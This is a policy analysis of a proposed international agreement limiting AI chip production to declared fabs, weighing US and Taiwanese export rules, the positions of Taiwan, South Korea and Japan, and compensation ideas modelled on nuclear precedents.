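American licences for foreign-owned fabs in China come closest to a barred line. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC used to have standing permission to bring American tools into certain Chinese plants. The Commerce Department revoked that permission in 2025 and switched to annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department said at the time that it did not intend to license upgrades. A year later, Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising its Chinese production in close cooperation with Washington, so the limit appears to be negotiable.

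SK Hynix's experience shows how such a limit can put other investment at risk. The company wanted American tools to fill empty space at its plant in Dalian, which makes memory chips for storage, and argued that the extra income would help its subsidiary Solidigm build two plants in New York for about $45 billion. AsiaOne reports that Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler did not want to let more American tools into China to expand or upgrade capacity. In early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. Solidigm said it was still looking at locations around the world, so the licence for the Dalian tools may not have been the only reason.

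TSMC's new instructions for Chinese customers go further than these rules, because they depend on what the chip is. Affected designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but only if they use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC also wants more information about the customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. A foundry can evidently sort its orders this way when it has a strong reason to cooperate, but an agreement would also have to work when the foundry's owner, or its government, wanted to cheat.

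Taiwan's rules are meant to keep its lead, and the United States' rules are meant to keep China behind and bring production home. None were written to cap AI. In each case, one government controls something the fab's owner needs, such as permission to invest, money or tools, and can change the terms when it likes. A shared list of declared fabs would require rival governments to agree on the terms and keep them unchanged for years.

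### Who would choose the sites?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto a list of permitted fabs in the Executive Council, and both would have a stake in which fabs were on it. The US government bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, so it would lose money by barring Intel's fabs from making AI chips. China would want its own fabs on the list and might object to new American ones.

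Taiwan would have most of the declared capacity but no seat on the council, and it could not easily sign the treaty because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow the chip agreement and accept routine inspections and inspections of suspect sites.

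The precedent helps more with the legal problem than the political one. Taiwan's nuclear programme consists of a few power reactors and research facilities, while chips are its most important industry. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Taiwan's leaders have already expressed discomfort about restricting the business that gave the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. The draft treaty would give Beijing a veto over part of that business.

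Taiwan would probably refuse to let Chinese inspectors into TSMC's fabs. Under the Iran deal, Iran agreed to accept inspectors generally from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. Taiwan could ask for the same rule, and China would then have to rely on inspectors from other countries, as the United States did in Iran.

A closed list might still appeal to Taiwan if it included few foreign sites. Many Taiwanese regard their dominance in chips as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a strong interest in protecting the island. Because such a list would preserve that dominance, the United States and Japan would want the fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto included.

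### Could a partial coalition be enough?

Some countries would refuse to join, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that an agreement could work without them. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all the equipment and factories needed for advanced AI chips. Countries outside it could not buy accelerators or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

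According to the post, companies in countries outside the coalition could also undercut members' companies, which would have to pay for compliance. AI researchers could move to those countries, and better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips. The post proposes responding with trade restrictions, bans on helping foreign projects and, in extreme cases, sabotage. Its argument is most persuasive on hardware, because nobody outside such a coalition could build a leading-edge fab soon.

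But that conclusion depends on which countries join, and a list of declared fabs would make some essential countries less willing to join. Samsung and SK Hynix together sell about 83% of the world's HBM, so South Korea could disrupt production at the declared fabs by staying out, and at least one of its own lines would be barred. Japan makes many of the tools and materials that fabs need, and its chipmaker Rapidus would be barred too. The Netherlands has no leading-edge fab to lose, but ASML would sell fewer EUV machines if companies had fewer places to install them.

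The United States could pressure its allies. It claims authority under its Foreign Direct Product Rule over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan plans to align its export controls with that rule as part of a trade agreement with Washington. Similar bargains could bring South Korea and Japan into a chip agreement, but pressure alone would give them little reason to stay once American policy changed.

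### What barred countries would get in return

Iran accepted limits on Natanz and Fordow in return for sanctions relief, and its oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. Japan and South Korea face no such sanctions, so other governments would have to offer them something else.

The draft treaty's main incentive, permission to make and own AI chips under supervision, would do little to attract a country whose production lines were all barred from making them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters, and helping poorer members with technical support and part of the costs. Access to the clusters would be worth more to Japan or South Korea if the agreement guaranteed an amount of computing and a price.

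The owners of barred lines might want cash as well. A foundry charges by the wafer, so a line can earn about as much from phone chips as from accelerators, but only if the owner can fill it. Suppose a line can make 20,000 wafers a month, which sell for $20,000 each. If the ban cut orders from 90% of capacity to 60%, the owner would lose $1.44 billion in sales a year. Samsung's contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Texas is worth $16.5 billion through 2033, or about $2 billion a year. Samsung would expect compensation on that scale if the agreement classed the chip as an accelerator and barred the fab.

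Governments could afford payments of that size, given what companies spend on AI. Dependence is harder to compensate, because a country that could not make accelerators would have to trust others to keep supplying them. Chinese designers learned from the rules of November 2026 how suddenly a supplier can stop.

Governments have faced a similar problem with reactor fuel. In 2019 the IAEA finished stocking a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supplies fail for political reasons. The reserve was meant to give them less reason to build their own enrichment plants. A reserve of AI chips could serve the same purpose, but it would be much more expensive to maintain because chips, unlike uranium, become outdated within a few years. The host country would also be tempted to take the chips for itself.

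Another option would be to suspend the ban if the declared fabs stopped deliveries, so that Japan could start making accelerators at a barred line. It would still have to wait at least five months for the first ones, so it would probably want the reserve as well. The Iran deal had a comparable provision in paragraph 26, which records Iran's position that reimposed sanctions would be grounds to stop carrying out some or all of its commitments. Iran cited it when it began dropping the limits in 2019, but doing so did not bring back the sanctions relief.
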